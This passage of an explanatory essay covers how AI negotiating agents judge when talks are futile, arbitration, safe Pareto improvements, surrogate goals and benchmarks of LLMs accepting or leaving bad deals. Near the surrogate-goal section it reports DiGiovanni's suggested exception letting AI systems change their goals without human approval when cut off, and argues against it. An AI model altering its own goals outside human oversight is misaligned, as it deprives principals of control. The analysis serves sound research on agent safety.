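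Zartman can also explain away cases that don't fit his theory. If talks begin without a hurting stalemate, he can say they weren't sincere. Such cases can be evidence against the theory only if observers judge sincerity without looking at ripeness.

Amer tested the theory on the war in Cambodia, which began when Vietnam intervened in late 1978 and formally ended in 1991. He found that it may help to explain how the Cambodian parties came to settle, but not how the neighbouring states or the major powers did, so overall it had no explanatory value. This is a demanding test, since Zartman's 2000 account covers only why negotiations open. Still, the case shows that it is hard to judge whether a conflict is ripe when it involves several layers of parties, some of which may be hurting while others are not.

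A single side can be divided. Readiness theory, a later version of ripeness theory described by the research service GSDRC, accounts for how willing each faction is to negotiate instead of treating the leader as the whole party. Under this theory, a conflict becomes riper as a broader coalition in the centre favours a settlement.

Ripeness theory is weak as a forecast and more useful as a set of questions about the other side: does it think it can win without a deal, does waiting hurt it, and does it believe anyone will return its concessions? If the answers are discouraging, a better proposal may achieve little for now, but that is not a reason to break off contact. Chester Crocker, who spent years mediating between Angola and South Africa before their war reached a stalemate in 1988, insisted that the absence of ripeness "does not tell us to walk away and do nothing".

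### For now, with these options, or with this party

An agent can mean several things when it says there is no point in talking. It should know which one it means, because each would give it a different reason to resume negotiating.

Talk may be futile only for now. Cambodia's four warring parties met in Indonesia with Vietnam, Laos and other states in the region in July 1988 and February 1989, and a month-long conference in Paris followed that summer. None of these meetings produced an agreement, yet the conflict was formally over two years later. An agent whose talks have failed should decide what change would make it try again, such as a failed offensive or a new budget. Setting a date instead works poorly when nothing is likely to change by itself. Zartman (2007), in *Ripeness revisited*, describes stalemates that are stable and comfortable enough for the parties to live with, since staying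 put requires no risky decision, and such a deadlock can last for years without becoming any riper for negotiation.

Further talk may be futile only for the options under discussion. The buyer of the machine stopped because no likely price was worth another round. If the buyer thought there was a one in ten chance that the seller would agree to rent out the machine, and that renting would gain it 15, this option would add 1.5 to its expected gain, enough to justify another round. Mancini's proofs also cover only the options under discussion. When Alice's agent concludes that no meeting time is left, it has ruled out only the times and lengths that the two agents set out to discuss. They could still settle the matter by telephone or in writing.

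Finally, talk may be futile with this particular party. Zartman calls parties "spoilers" when they prefer the status quo to anything except winning and demand power without a programme for dealing with grievances. Neither better timing nor a new option will produce a deal with a party that really has such preferences. But this is the easiest of the three conclusions to reach too soon, because opponents who are merely holding out have reason to look like spoilers, and people under pressure tend to think worse of their enemies.

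Further talk may also be futile with one person rather than with the whole party. A study of Rhodesia that Zartman discusses found that a new leader can make a party recognise a stalemate the previous leader had denied, even though nothing on the ground has changed. Other negotiators are willing to settle but can't make their own side comply. In that case, an agent can look for someone with the authority to make a deal before it gives up on the party.

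### Quitting too early and quitting too late

Small mistakes in timing cost the buyer of the machine little. If sellers accept any price above their cost, a buyer that makes one offer and then leaves gains 4 on average after costs. A second offer raises the average to 4.5, but a third offer of 95 lowers it to 4.2, and a fourth of 97.5 lowers it to 3.7. Never opening talks would cost the buyer far more than leaving one round too soon or too late. Never leaving would too, because half of the sellers can't accept any price the buyer would pay, and each extra round with one of them costs another 1.

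Larger stakes justify more patience. If all the prices in the example were ten times as high and a round still cost 1, the buyer should make four offers instead of two before giving up. In a war, even a small chance of a settlement can be worth a great deal and a meeting takes few resources, so it can be right to keep negotiating through many failures.

When the other side benefits from delay, an agent may have to leave while there is still a fair chance of a deal. If a state's chance of winning a prize worth 100 falls by ten percentage points for every month it spends talking, each month weakens its bargaining position by 10, on top of any other losses from the talks. Delay can also harm other people, as when two companies argue over who should clean up a leak that is still spreading. An agent that counts only its own losses will then talk for too long.

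Quitting early does less harm if the agent can resume talks later. A buyer, for example, can leave its last offer open for a week. This gives a seller that was holding out time to reconsider, and the buyer loses little by waiting if it doesn't need the machine before then. Quitting is much more serious when it leads to something irreversible, such as an attack or the sale of the machine to somebody else.

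An agent that keeps negotiating too long can count the wasted rounds, but one that leaves too early usually never learns what it missed, so its records make early exits look better than they were. When continuing would do little harm, the agent can correct for this by occasionally continuing past its usual stopping point and recording what happens. Language models sometimes make a third mistake, which is to accept a bad deal when they should have left. Researchers can measure this directly because they know what each side's outside option was worth.

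## What to do when talks fail

When talks end without a deal, each agent goes back to choosing its best action, but it can now use what it learned. Suppose A and B, the agents sharing a computing cluster, fail to agree on the odds of a coin toss. Before the talks, A thought there was a 30 per cent chance that B would yield, so it valued taking the cluster at 3 and yielding at 2. During the talks, B explained that its own machine is too small to run even a short version of its job, and A confirmed this from the machine's published specifications. B would get nothing by yielding, so A lowers its estimate to 5 per cent. Taking the cluster is now worth 0.5 to A, so A yields and avoids a crash.

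An agent usually has other choices besides fighting and giving way:

| Course | When it suits | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the outside option | It is still available and beats the other courses | It may have got worse during the talks |
| Separate the activities | The agents clash only over something they can copy or divide | Duplicated work |
| Agree on a limited truce | Fighting hurts both, and neither gains much from delay | One side uses the time to grow stronger |
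| Bring in a mediator | A deal probably exists, but the parties hide information or distrust each other | More time spent without a result |
| Submit to an arbitrator | Both need a decision and can live with losing | A binding decision that suits one side badly |
| Refer the matter to the principals | The dispute is about goals or exceeds the agents' authority | Delay, and the principals may disagree too |
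| Act alone | The action is within the agent's authority and easy to reverse | The other side may take it for an attack |

The three agents that Anthropic told to migrate one backend to three languages could have separated their activities by each working on its own copy of the code. This would have tripled the work for one usable result, but their principals could then have chosen among finished versions.

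A limited truce stops the fighting without settling the dispute, as when Anthropic's agents stood down. It should specify what each side will not do, for how long, and how the other side can check. A truce can favour one side even when its terms are the same for both. For example, if A and B agree to leave the cluster idle until one in the morning, A misses its midnight deadline, but B can still finish by eight.

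Asking the owners to settle a dispute takes up their time, so an agent should ask only if the answer is likely to matter. Suppose A thinks there is a one in five chance that its owner would rather let B go first, and a wrong guess would lower the owner's utility by 10. Asking then saves 2 on average, and A should ask if the interruption and delay would lower utility by less than that. The message should include both sides' last offers and what A will do if it hears nothing. If A and B write it together, both owners hear both sides.

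Failed talks don't give an agent any new authority. A can save its data or start the smaller job on its own machine, but it still has no right to lock B out. It should tell B what it is about to do, so that B doesn't mistake a precaution for sabotage.

### Mediators and arbitrators

A mediator helps the parties find an agreement but can't impose one. Suppose a contractor wants $70 for some work and the client offers $40. A mediator can ask each privately whether they would accept $55, and announce a deal only if both say yes. If the contractor says yes and the client says no, the client doesn't find out that the contractor was willing to come down. Either party may still bluff by saying no in the hope of a better proposal.

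An arbitrator decides the dispute. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can impose any settlement that seems reasonable (IZA World of Labor, *Alternative dispute resolution*). In final-offer arbitration, each side submits a last offer and the arbitrator must choose one of the two.

Conventional arbitration can discourage concessions. If the contractor asks for $80, the client offers $40, and the arbitrator splits the difference, the contractor gets $60. If the contractor had already come down to $60, it would have got only $50, so both sides have a reason to hold out during the talks. Researchers call this the chilling effect. The two sides can reduce it by agreeing not to show the arbitrator any offers from the talks.

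Final-offer arbitration penalises exaggeration because the arbitrator must choose one side's final offer. If the contractor demands $80, the other side offers $40, and the arbitrator thinks $55 is fair, the contractor gets $40 because that is closer to $55. If the contractor had asked for $65, it would have got $65.

Requiring the arbitrator to pick the offer closer to their idea of a fair price doesn't bring the two offers all the way together. Suppose both sides think that price is equally likely to be anything from $40 to $70, and the client offers $40. If the contractor asks for $70, it wins half the time and gets $55 on average. Asking for $60 or $80 would get it only about $53. The contractor therefore asks for $70, and by the same reasoning the client offers $40. If a hearing costs each side $5, both would be better off settling anywhere between $50 and $60, and wanting to avoid a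 gamble is another reason to settle.

Optimism can prevent such a settlement. In a 1983 experiment by Margaret Neale and Max Bazerman, participants put the chance that the arbitrator would choose their offer at 68 per cent on average, although the two sides' chances can't add up to more than 100 per cent. If the contractor and the client each put their own chance at 68 per cent, the contractor would refuse anything below $55.40 and the client would pay no more than $54.60. *The Chilling Effect Of Optimism* reports laboratory experiments in which optimistic expectations pushed final positions further apart and made disputes more likely.

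Farber, Currie and colleagues (1992) tested the chilling effect in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*. Disputes were much less common when no arbitrator was available and participants who failed to agree lost everything they were bargaining over. Final-offer arbitration led to at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration, contrary to what its supporters expected.

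Another series of laboratory experiments also found a chilling effect but ranked the forms of arbitration differently. Without arbitration, about 10 per cent of negotiations failed and left both sides with nothing, compared with one in three that ended in dispute under conventional arbitration. Under final-offer arbitration, the dispute rate was only slightly higher than without arbitration, and 80 per cent of pairs split the money equally, compared with fewer than half without an arbitrator. IZA World of Labor calls the evidence on which form produces more settlements mixed. *A comparison of conventional, final offer, and combined arbitration for dispute resolution* shows the risk of relying on theory here. A combined procedure that should have brought the offers together led to the most disputes in the laboratory, and conventional arbitration led to the fewest.

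The choice of arbitration rules affects more than the number of disputes. In the contractor's case, an arbitrator who thinks $55 is fair can award exactly that under conventional rules, but may have to choose between $40 and $70 under final-offer rules. Fluet and Gabuthy (2014), in *Conventional versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, find that parties spend less on misrepresenting their case under final-offer arbitration, but that decisions are less accurate, so they recommend conventional arbitration where accuracy is very valuable.

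Parties can also try mediation first and go to arbitration if it fails. The National Academy of Arbitrators mentions that Wisconsin experimented with this for labour disputes. If the same person fills both roles, the parties have a reason to keep secrets from the mediator.

### Limiting the damage in advance

Before they start negotiating, agents can limit the harm that failed talks would do. They can choose an arbitrator, agree that an old contract will stay in force until they sign a new one, or rule out certain hostile acts. An agent can also take some precautions without the other's agreement. If A saves its progress every ten minutes, it loses at most ten minutes of work in a crash instead of the whole night's.

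These precautions can be worthwhile even when they make failure more common, as arbitration did in the experiments. Suppose two agents are bargaining over $100. If 10 per cent of negotiations fail and each failure destroys the $100, the average loss is $10. If a third of negotiations go to an arbitrator and each hearing costs $12, the average loss is $4. Arbitration is better in this example as long as a hearing costs less than $30.

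But a precaution can change how the agents behave in ways that cancel its benefit. Suppose the administrators of the cluster program it to send both jobs back to their owners' machines if A and B both try to take it. Each then gets 2 instead of 0. Neither loses anything by trying to take the cluster, so both try every night and get 2, the same as they averaged when they were guessing. An agent that had expected the other to back down would be worse off and would oppose the change.

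### Replacing a conflict with a milder one

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for arrangements that avoid this problem. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. They call it safe if this is certain even when nobody knows how the original conflict would have turned out.

In their example, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it. By default, both raise armies, and they go to war if both demand it. Under the alternative arrangement, neither raises an army and each sends only its leader. If both leaders demand the desert, nobody gets hurt, but the commissions have to treat this outcome as being as bad as war. The countries could ensure this by paying the commissions according to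 the payoffs in the fourth column:

| Aliceland | Bobbesia | With armies | Without armies, as the commissions count it | Without armies, in reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demands | Demands | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Demands | Yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Yields | Demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Yields | Yields | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case the result is unchanged.

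If the commissions acted on the real payoffs in the last column, each would always demand the desert. Demanding would get it 1 instead of 0 if the other side also demanded the desert, and 2 instead of 1 if the other side yielded. Both countries would then get 1. Aliceland would refuse this arrangement if it had expected Bobbesia to yield, because it would get 1 instead of 2.

A and B both refused a coin toss when each expected the other to back down. They could accept a safe Pareto improvement while still expecting this. Suppose the administrators send both jobs home after a clash, but A and B have told the programs that choose for them to treat a clash as worth 0. If each program still takes the cluster with probability 0.8, they clash on 64 nights out of 100. Each agent gains 2 on those nights, so its average rises from 2 to 3.28.

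Each country's instruction has to depend on the other country giving the matching one. If Aliceland disarmed alone, Bobbesia could invade and get 5, leaving Aliceland with −5. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that representatives never choose an action when another is better for them whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is plausible for a program given only the payoffs, but people who know that nobody will die may be bolder, whatever their contract pays them.

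The arrangement also requires each side to check what the other's representative is trying to achieve. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids this requirement by having the parties play an otherwise meaningless "token game" and commit in advance to a specific action for each result. Anyone can see afterwards whether they did what they promised.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add payments between the players. In one of their games, two players can each dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. Another outcome gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0, so player 2 would never choose it.

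The players instead write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and reveal their answers at the same time. If only one writes "dare", they carry out the outcome worth 8, and player 1 makes a payment that leaves the darer with 5 and the other with 3. If both write "swerve", they split the 8 equally. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery that makes them actually dare 5 times in 12 and swerve otherwise, for an average of −2 each.

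Every payoff has moved halfway towards 5, so the players have the same incentives to dare or swerve as before, without having to pretend that a harmless outcome is harmful. They gain less than they would by removing the danger completely, because some danger has to remain to preserve those incentives.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player to see how often such arrangements exist. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method could improve 6.4 per cent of the games, and token games with payments could improve 46.3 per cent. But only one player could gain in 71 per cent of the games that payments could improve. Because the payoffs were random, these results are also weak evidence of how often real disputes would have a safe improvement.

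Parties can also renegotiate after ordinary bargaining has failed. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study programs that bargain as usual and, if the result is wasteful, replace it with one that is better for both. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of parties that honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the earlier example, where two sides could fight over $100 at a cost of $20 each, simulating the war raises each side's expected payoff from $30 to $50. But as with the princes who tossed a coin for a throne, someone has to make the loser honour the result.

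### Surrogate goals

A threat can do great harm if the target refuses and the threatener carries it out. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Tobias Baumann suggests giving an agent an extra, otherwise meaningless goal for others to threaten instead of its original goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, while working at the Center, and Baumann named it.

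*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant owner called David. A fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about him unless he buys a listing in its directory. Suppose spreading the rumours would cost the company $100 and David $5,000. David can tell his agent to treat a threat by the company to burn $100 of its own money as seriously as a threat to spread the rumours. Either threat is then equally likely to work and would cost the company the same to carry out. If the company threatens to burn the money and the agent refuses, David loses nothing. He is still as likely to buy the listing as before, so this surrogate goal protects him only from the harm of a refused threat.

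Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of getting language models to follow such an instruction, using 101 scenarios. The first explained the surrogate goal in the prompt, and the second trained the model on suitable responses. In the third, the model decided whether a message threatened the surrogate goal, translated any such threat into an ordinary one, and responded to the translation in a separate conversation. The fourth followed the same steps but used a model trained to translate.

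Training and the three-step methods matched the models' usual responses much better than the simple prompt did. The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat, so the surrogate goal should make no difference. In these scenarios, the models' choices shifted by about 1 to 5 per cent with the three-step methods and about 9 per cent with training. The tests used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and only allowed them to give in or refuse. The researchers didn't test whether a threatener would switch to the surrogate threat.

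A threatener will switch to surrogate threats only if it believes the surrogate goal is real. Suppose David's agent gives in to 40 per cent of ordinary threats, but the company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent doesn't really care about burned money. The company then expects a surrogate threat to work only 36 per cent of the time, so it threatens to spread rumours instead. If the agent gave in to 45 per cent of surrogate threats, the company's estimate would rise to 40.5 per cent and it would have reason to switch, but David would have to buy more listings. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* discusses this trade-off.

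The same page notes that making a surrogate goal credible can conflict with keeping it from interfering with the agent's other behaviour. If David's agent never cares about burning money outside of threats, a threatener has reason to doubt that it cares at all, but if the agent campaigns against burning banknotes, it wastes David's money.

### Reasons to refuse an improvement

Even if an arrangement would make everyone better off, an agent may worry that others will demand more once failure does less damage. In the simulated war, a side that makes an excessive demand no longer risks losing $20. DiGiovanni considers a condition called participation independence, under which an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had not joined the arrangement. The other side then loses nothing by joining, but it has to know what the agent would have demanded otherwise. That is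 easier to check if the agent is a program with readable code than if it is a person.

Agents may also worry about others who don't agree to simulate a war instead of fighting one. If A raises its demands because it expects a simulated war, and B hasn't agreed to simulate one, the two are more likely to fight a real war. DiGiovanni and his colleagues have shown when agents would each choose to take part, but their results depend on assumptions about how non-participants behave. DiGiovanni lists these assumptions as a subject for further research.

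The parties may also prefer different improvements. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a version of their game in which Aliceland could peacefully annex the desert if both countries demanded it. Aliceland would prefer this to the original arrangement, but Bobbesia wouldn't. If the countries insist on different arrangements, they may still go to war.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a country can accept whatever safe improvement the other side proposes, provided no further safe improvement is possible. For example, if annexation is worth 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia, Bobbesia still does better than the −3 it would get from war. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games, the players had a real conflict over which improvement to choose in only 0.2 per cent of games with the original method, but in 8.4 per cent with token games and payments. More options therefore create more conflicts,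 though even with token games and payments, most games with an improvement didn't produce one.

Principals should approve these arrangements in advance, because a surrogate goal changes what their agent tries to achieve. DiGiovanni worries that a strict ban on AI systems changing their goals without human approval could prevent them from adopting a surrogate goal when a conflict has cut them off from humans. He suggests an exception for such cases. But an agent might misuse the exception or misjudge whether it applies, so it is safer to ask the principals while they can still answer.

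### What to record when leaving

An agent that breaks off talks should record the last offers, its reason for stopping, and what would justify trying again. The buyer who gave up on a used machine after offering 80 and 90 could write:

- Last offers: the buyer offered 90 and the seller asked for 130. Both offers have lapsed.
- Reason for stopping: with the machine worth 100 to the buyer, another offer was worth less than the cost of a round.
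- Reopen talks if: the seller asks for less than 99, the seller becomes willing to rent out the machine, or the machine becomes worth at least 105 to the buyer.

The 105 comes from repeating the buyer's earlier calculation. The best offer would then be 97.50, which has a 15 per cent chance of gaining the buyer 7.50. The expected gain is about 1.13, slightly more than the cost of a round.

The buyer can tell whether a condition this specific has been met, which makes it more useful than a note to try again when circumstances change. The buyer should tell the seller that it would consider renting, but keep the figure of 105 private, since the seller could use it to hold out for a higher price.

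The record should also separate what the agent verified from what the other side claimed, and list any promises that still apply, such as a truce or a confidentiality agreement. A software agent may no longer be running when the conditions for reopening talks arise, so it should leave the record with its principal and say who will watch for those conditions.

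## Testing whether agents reach good deals and leave bad ones

A principal usually sees the deals an agent brings back but not the ones it missed, and may not notice when a deal was worse than no deal. Evaluators therefore have to test how well an agent negotiates on conflicts whose best result they already know.

### Why the share of deals misleads

The number of negotiations that end in a deal is the easiest result to count. Suppose two agents, Eager and Picky, each take part in 200 negotiations, and a deal that benefits both sides is possible in only 100 of them. An agent gains 5 for a good deal, loses 5 for a deal below its reservation value, and loses 0.1 for each round of talks.

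| | Eager | Picky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good deal possible: good deals made | 93 | 88 |
| Good deal possible: deals below reservation value | 5 | 0 |
| Good deal possible: no deal | 2 | 12 |
| No good deal possible: deals below reservation value | 60 | 2 |
| No good deal possible: no deal | 40 | 98 |
| Share of all talks ending in a deal | 79% | 45% |
| Average rounds per negotiation | 3 | 6 |
| Total gain after the cost of rounds | 80 | 310 |

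Eager closes far more deals than Picky but earns about a quarter as much. A test that used only the 100 promising cases would rank Eager higher. Both agents gain 440 before costs in those cases, but Eager needs fewer rounds, so it ends with 410 to Picky's 380. A test that used only hopeless cases would be no better, because an agent that refused every deal would get a perfect score.

A test therefore needs both negotiations that can end in a good deal and hopeless ones, with separate results for each, because principals face different mixtures of the two. With these numbers, Eager is the better choice if fewer than about one negotiation in ten is hopeless.

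Agents with a high deal rate can also be making deals that lose them money when a good deal is always possible. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. The seller's cost was 30 per unit and the retail price was 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high, at about 80 units, or low, at about 40. Neither side had a profitable alternative to a deal, and some contract would always have benefited both.

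The study covers 9,840 negotiations. In the main block of 2,160, each model bargained with a copy of itself, and 98.9 per cent of these negotiations ended in a deal. Even the three oldest models agreed 96.8 per cent of the time. But in 19.2 per cent of their negotiations, one side accepted a contract on which it should have expected to lose money, despite instructions to refuse such contracts. The rate was 0.6 per cent for the middle group of models and zero for the three strongest.

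Accounting for delay can also change the models' ranking. The models took 2.98 rounds on average, while perfectly rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max captured 98.7 per cent of the possible gains but took 3.75 rounds, the most of any model. When Liang and Xu reduced the value of a deal for every round of delay, Qwen3-Max kept only 50.8 per cent and fell below all three older models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 captured almost the same gains in 2.68 rounds and kept 76.9 per cent. The reductions were steep, up to 60 per cent a round for one side in some conditions, and Liang and Xu treat these figures as a stress test. A round between programs takes seconds, so Qwen3-Max's slowness would matter much more if a person had to approve every offer.

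Many tests include only negotiations where a deal is possible. In the MIT competition, every chair could have been sold at a price that suited both sides. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used a house sale in which the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, while four small OpenAI models settled between $225,000 and $228,500.

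Shah and colleagues then told the models that the buyer or the seller had a strong or weak outside option and was under more or less time pressure. When the models also had a description of the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six versions, even when the seller was in the stronger position. Since a deal was always possible, the test can't show whether these models would have left a bad one, but there is little reason to trust a model to do so if its price stays the same when its outside option changes.

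Testers could check whether an agent accepts good deals and leaves bad ones by using pairs of cases that differ in one number. Suppose a seller's last offer for a lamp is $70. The buyer should leave if a shop sells the same lamp for $60, and accept if the shop charges $80. An agent that always accepts or always leaves would get only half of these cases right.

### Whether language models leave when they should

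Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations. Five models each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. All 25 pairings bargained over the same 600 second-hand and retail products, 200 of which had no price that could benefit both sides. Each agent knew its own price limit, could look up past prices for the product, and had ten rounds to bargain.

In the 200 hopeless cases, a deal always breaks somebody's limit. Buyers broke theirs at most 0.40 per cent of the time, whichever model was playing. Sellers did so more often:

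| Model as seller | Hopeless cases in which it sold below its limit |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60% |
| o3 | 0% |

In the paper's own tournament, at least 98 per cent of the hopeless negotiations ended without a deal. This fits poorly with its opening claim, based on earlier studies mostly from 2024, that leading models systematically accept losing deals and fail to walk away. All five models in the tournament date from 2025 and their makers have since replaced them, so even these low failure rates may be out of date.

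The average also doesn't show that most of the bad sales were to one buyer, o3. Each model was the seller in 1,000 hopeless cases, 200 against each buyer. GPT-4.1's rate of 2.30 per cent is 23 bad sales. Its rate against o3 was 11.5 per cent of 200, which is also 23, so all of its bad sales were to o3. The same arithmetic shows that all 19 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's were too. Of the 55 bad sales in the tournament, 50 were to o3. Against the other four buyers, sellers broke their limits 5 times in 4,000 negotiations.

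Bergemann and colleagues think o3 pressured weaker sellers into these deals. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model. Suppose a seller's minimum for a laptop is $1,100 and the buyer's maximum is $850. If the seller gives in at $840, the buyer gains $10, the seller loses $260, and together they are $250 worse off. A test that measures only the buyer's result would count this as a success.

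An agent's limit may thus hold against most opponents and fail against one, so testers need to vary the opponents. Liang and Xu's results support this. When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, the buyer took 91 per cent of the gains, but much of that success came from facing a weak seller. Against models from other companies, Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller, keeping only 27 per cent.

In the cases with possible gains, o3 didn't lose deals by being firm. As a buyer, it reached a deal 98.0 per cent of the time and kept 47.2 per cent of the gains. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but reached the fewest deals (86.4 per cent) and kept the smallest share of the gains (24.3 per cent). Conceding quickly is different from being warm, and it was warmth that helped agents close deals in the MIT competition.

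### A scripted opponent

When two language models bargain badly, it can be hard to tell which is at fault. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with TERMS-Bench, a test in which the opponent is a program. The program has a hidden limit, a degree of urgency and a bargaining stance, and fixed rules determine its offers, acceptances and exits. A language model only puts the program's decisions into words. The program never goes beyond its limit, so when no deal falls within both sides' limits, any deal reached is the tested model's mistake.

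Thirteen models each played 1,800 negotiations, a third of them hopeless. Twelve never made a deal in a hopeless case, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus made one in 600. Their results in the other cases differed much more:

| | Deals where a good one was possible | Share of the possible gains | Deals in hopeless cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% | 0 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 0 |
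| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% | 0 |
| Simple rule | 99.9% | 39% | 0 |

(Apart from GPT-4o-mini, no model agreed in fewer than 95.1 per cent of the promising cases according to the paper's table of results, or 93.4 per cent according to its text.)

GPT-4o-mini avoided every bad deal but missed almost half of the good ones. A simple program that moves 30 per cent of the remaining way towards its limit with each offer avoided bad deals as reliably as the best language models and closed as many good ones. A few lines of code can pass this part of the test because the agent only has to compare a price with a limit it already has.

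Finding no bad deals in 600 cases also doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that accepted a bad deal in one of every 200 hopeless cases, on average, would still have a 5 per cent chance of accepting none in 600 independent cases. That failure rate might be harmless for someone selling a bicycle but not for a company that negotiates with thousands of suppliers a week.

Counting deals can miss failures. Zhang and colleagues report that GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, sometimes broke its limit in cases where no deal could satisfy both sides, although it never made a deal in one. If a buyer's limit is 100 and the seller's is 110, a buyer that offers 104 has already failed, even though the seller refuses. Testers should therefore check every offer as well as the final deals.

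Avoiding a bad deal is also easier than recognising that no good deal exists. An agent that refuses every offer beyond its limit can negotiate for ten pointless rounds and still get a perfect score for avoiding bad deals. Bergemann and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish an agent that leaves from one that runs out of rounds. Zhang and colleagues do count how often an agent says that no deal is possible and ends the talks, and they found that models differed widely.

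The models were poor at learning about their opponent during the talks, which an agent has to do to judge when further talk is futile. In each round, Zhang and colleagues asked the model to estimate the opponent's limit, urgency and stance. For all the leading models, the combined error in these estimates stayed level or grew over the ten rounds. Telling a model the exact probabilities didn't reliably improve its results. For Claude Opus 4.7, it closed only 1 per cent of the gap with the best possible strategy.

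All 13 models also earned slightly less when the opponent's words gave honest clues to its stance than when they gave few clues, although for some models the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think friendly wording led the models to concede too much. In a second version of the test, based on Amazon products and their price histories, the effect was weaker for all 11 models tested.

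### How much the set-up helps

The agents in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament had a lot of help. They could chat freely, but only a separate, formal offer was binding, so a vague message couldn't commit an agent to a price. Their instructions defined the limit, gave the formula for the payoff, forbade any deal with a negative payoff, and required a step-by-step check before every decision. The agents could also use a command to leave the talks at any time.

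Every model received the same instructions, so the tournament can't show how much each of these aids contributed. The aids weren't always enough. GPT-4.1 had to calculate its payoff before accepting, but still sold at a loss in more than a tenth of its hopeless negotiations with o3.

GPT-4o-mini's results in two other studies suggest that an agent is much more likely to accept a bad deal when its limit is hard to check. In TERMS-Bench, it only had to compare two prices, and it never accepted a bad deal in a hopeless case. In the supply-chain study, copies of it made a loss-making contract in 36.2 per cent of negotiations. Most of the losses fell on the buyer, which had to work out expected revenue from uncertain demand to tell whether a contract was worth signing, while the seller only had to multiply the quantity by the cost. However, GPT-4o-mini also turned down many good deals in TERMS-Bench,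 so general caution may explain some of its perfect record there.

Formal offers seem to make less difference to whether agents agree. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) compared free dialogue with a strict format for offers and replies, using two models and 30 trials per condition. In free dialogue, one model reached a deal about 97 per cent of the time and the other 93.3 per cent. With the strict format, both reached a deal in every trial, a difference of only one or two negotiations out of 30.

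The difference between formal offers and free dialogue looked much larger at first because the software missed some agreements in the free dialogues. This is a good reason to use formal offers in a test, even if they hardly change how agents behave. But Albayaydh and Zhao counted every agreement as a success, so their experiment can't show whether formal offers help agents leave bad deals.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether models would walk away from a negotiation in free conversation. Before ranking any models, they had each one negotiate with itself in a case where no deal was possible, and they kept only those that reliably walked away. They began with 326 models and ended with 13. But they also removed models for technical failures, for failing to complete another negotiation and for being near-copies of others, and they added some new ones, so the drop doesn't show how many models were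 unable to leave. The published ranking covers only models that passed, so it can't show which of them is best at leaving.

When a deal's payoff can be calculated, it is safest to have an ordinary program calculate it and block any acceptance below the limit, regardless of the model's reasoning. Liang and Xu recommend this for weaker models. Such a check would have stopped all 55 bad sales in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, but it can't help with missed deals or with terms that nobody has put a value on.

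### What training to close deals does

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models, versions of Qwen3 with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The models first learned to imitate negotiations that a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had held with itself. They then trained by reinforcement learning, bargaining with GPT-4.1 and receiving a reward after each negotiation.

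The table shows results for the models as sellers:

| | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger model, against GPT-4.1: deals where a good one was possible | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| Smaller model, against GPT-4.1: limit broken in hopeless cases | 4.00% | 0.50% | 4.00% |
| Smaller model, against o3-mini: limit broken in hopeless cases | 4.00% | 0.25% | 6.50% |

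Imitation made the models more selective. They kept a larger share of the gains when they agreed, and the smaller model almost stopped selling below its limit. But the larger model became too selective. Before training, it made a deal in 97.3 per cent of the promising cases against GPT-4.1 and kept 39.4 per cent of the gains from those deals, so it collected about 38 per cent of the available gains. After imitation, it kept at most 68 per cent of the gains when it agreed, but it agreed less than half the time, so it collected no more than about 34 per cent of the available gains.

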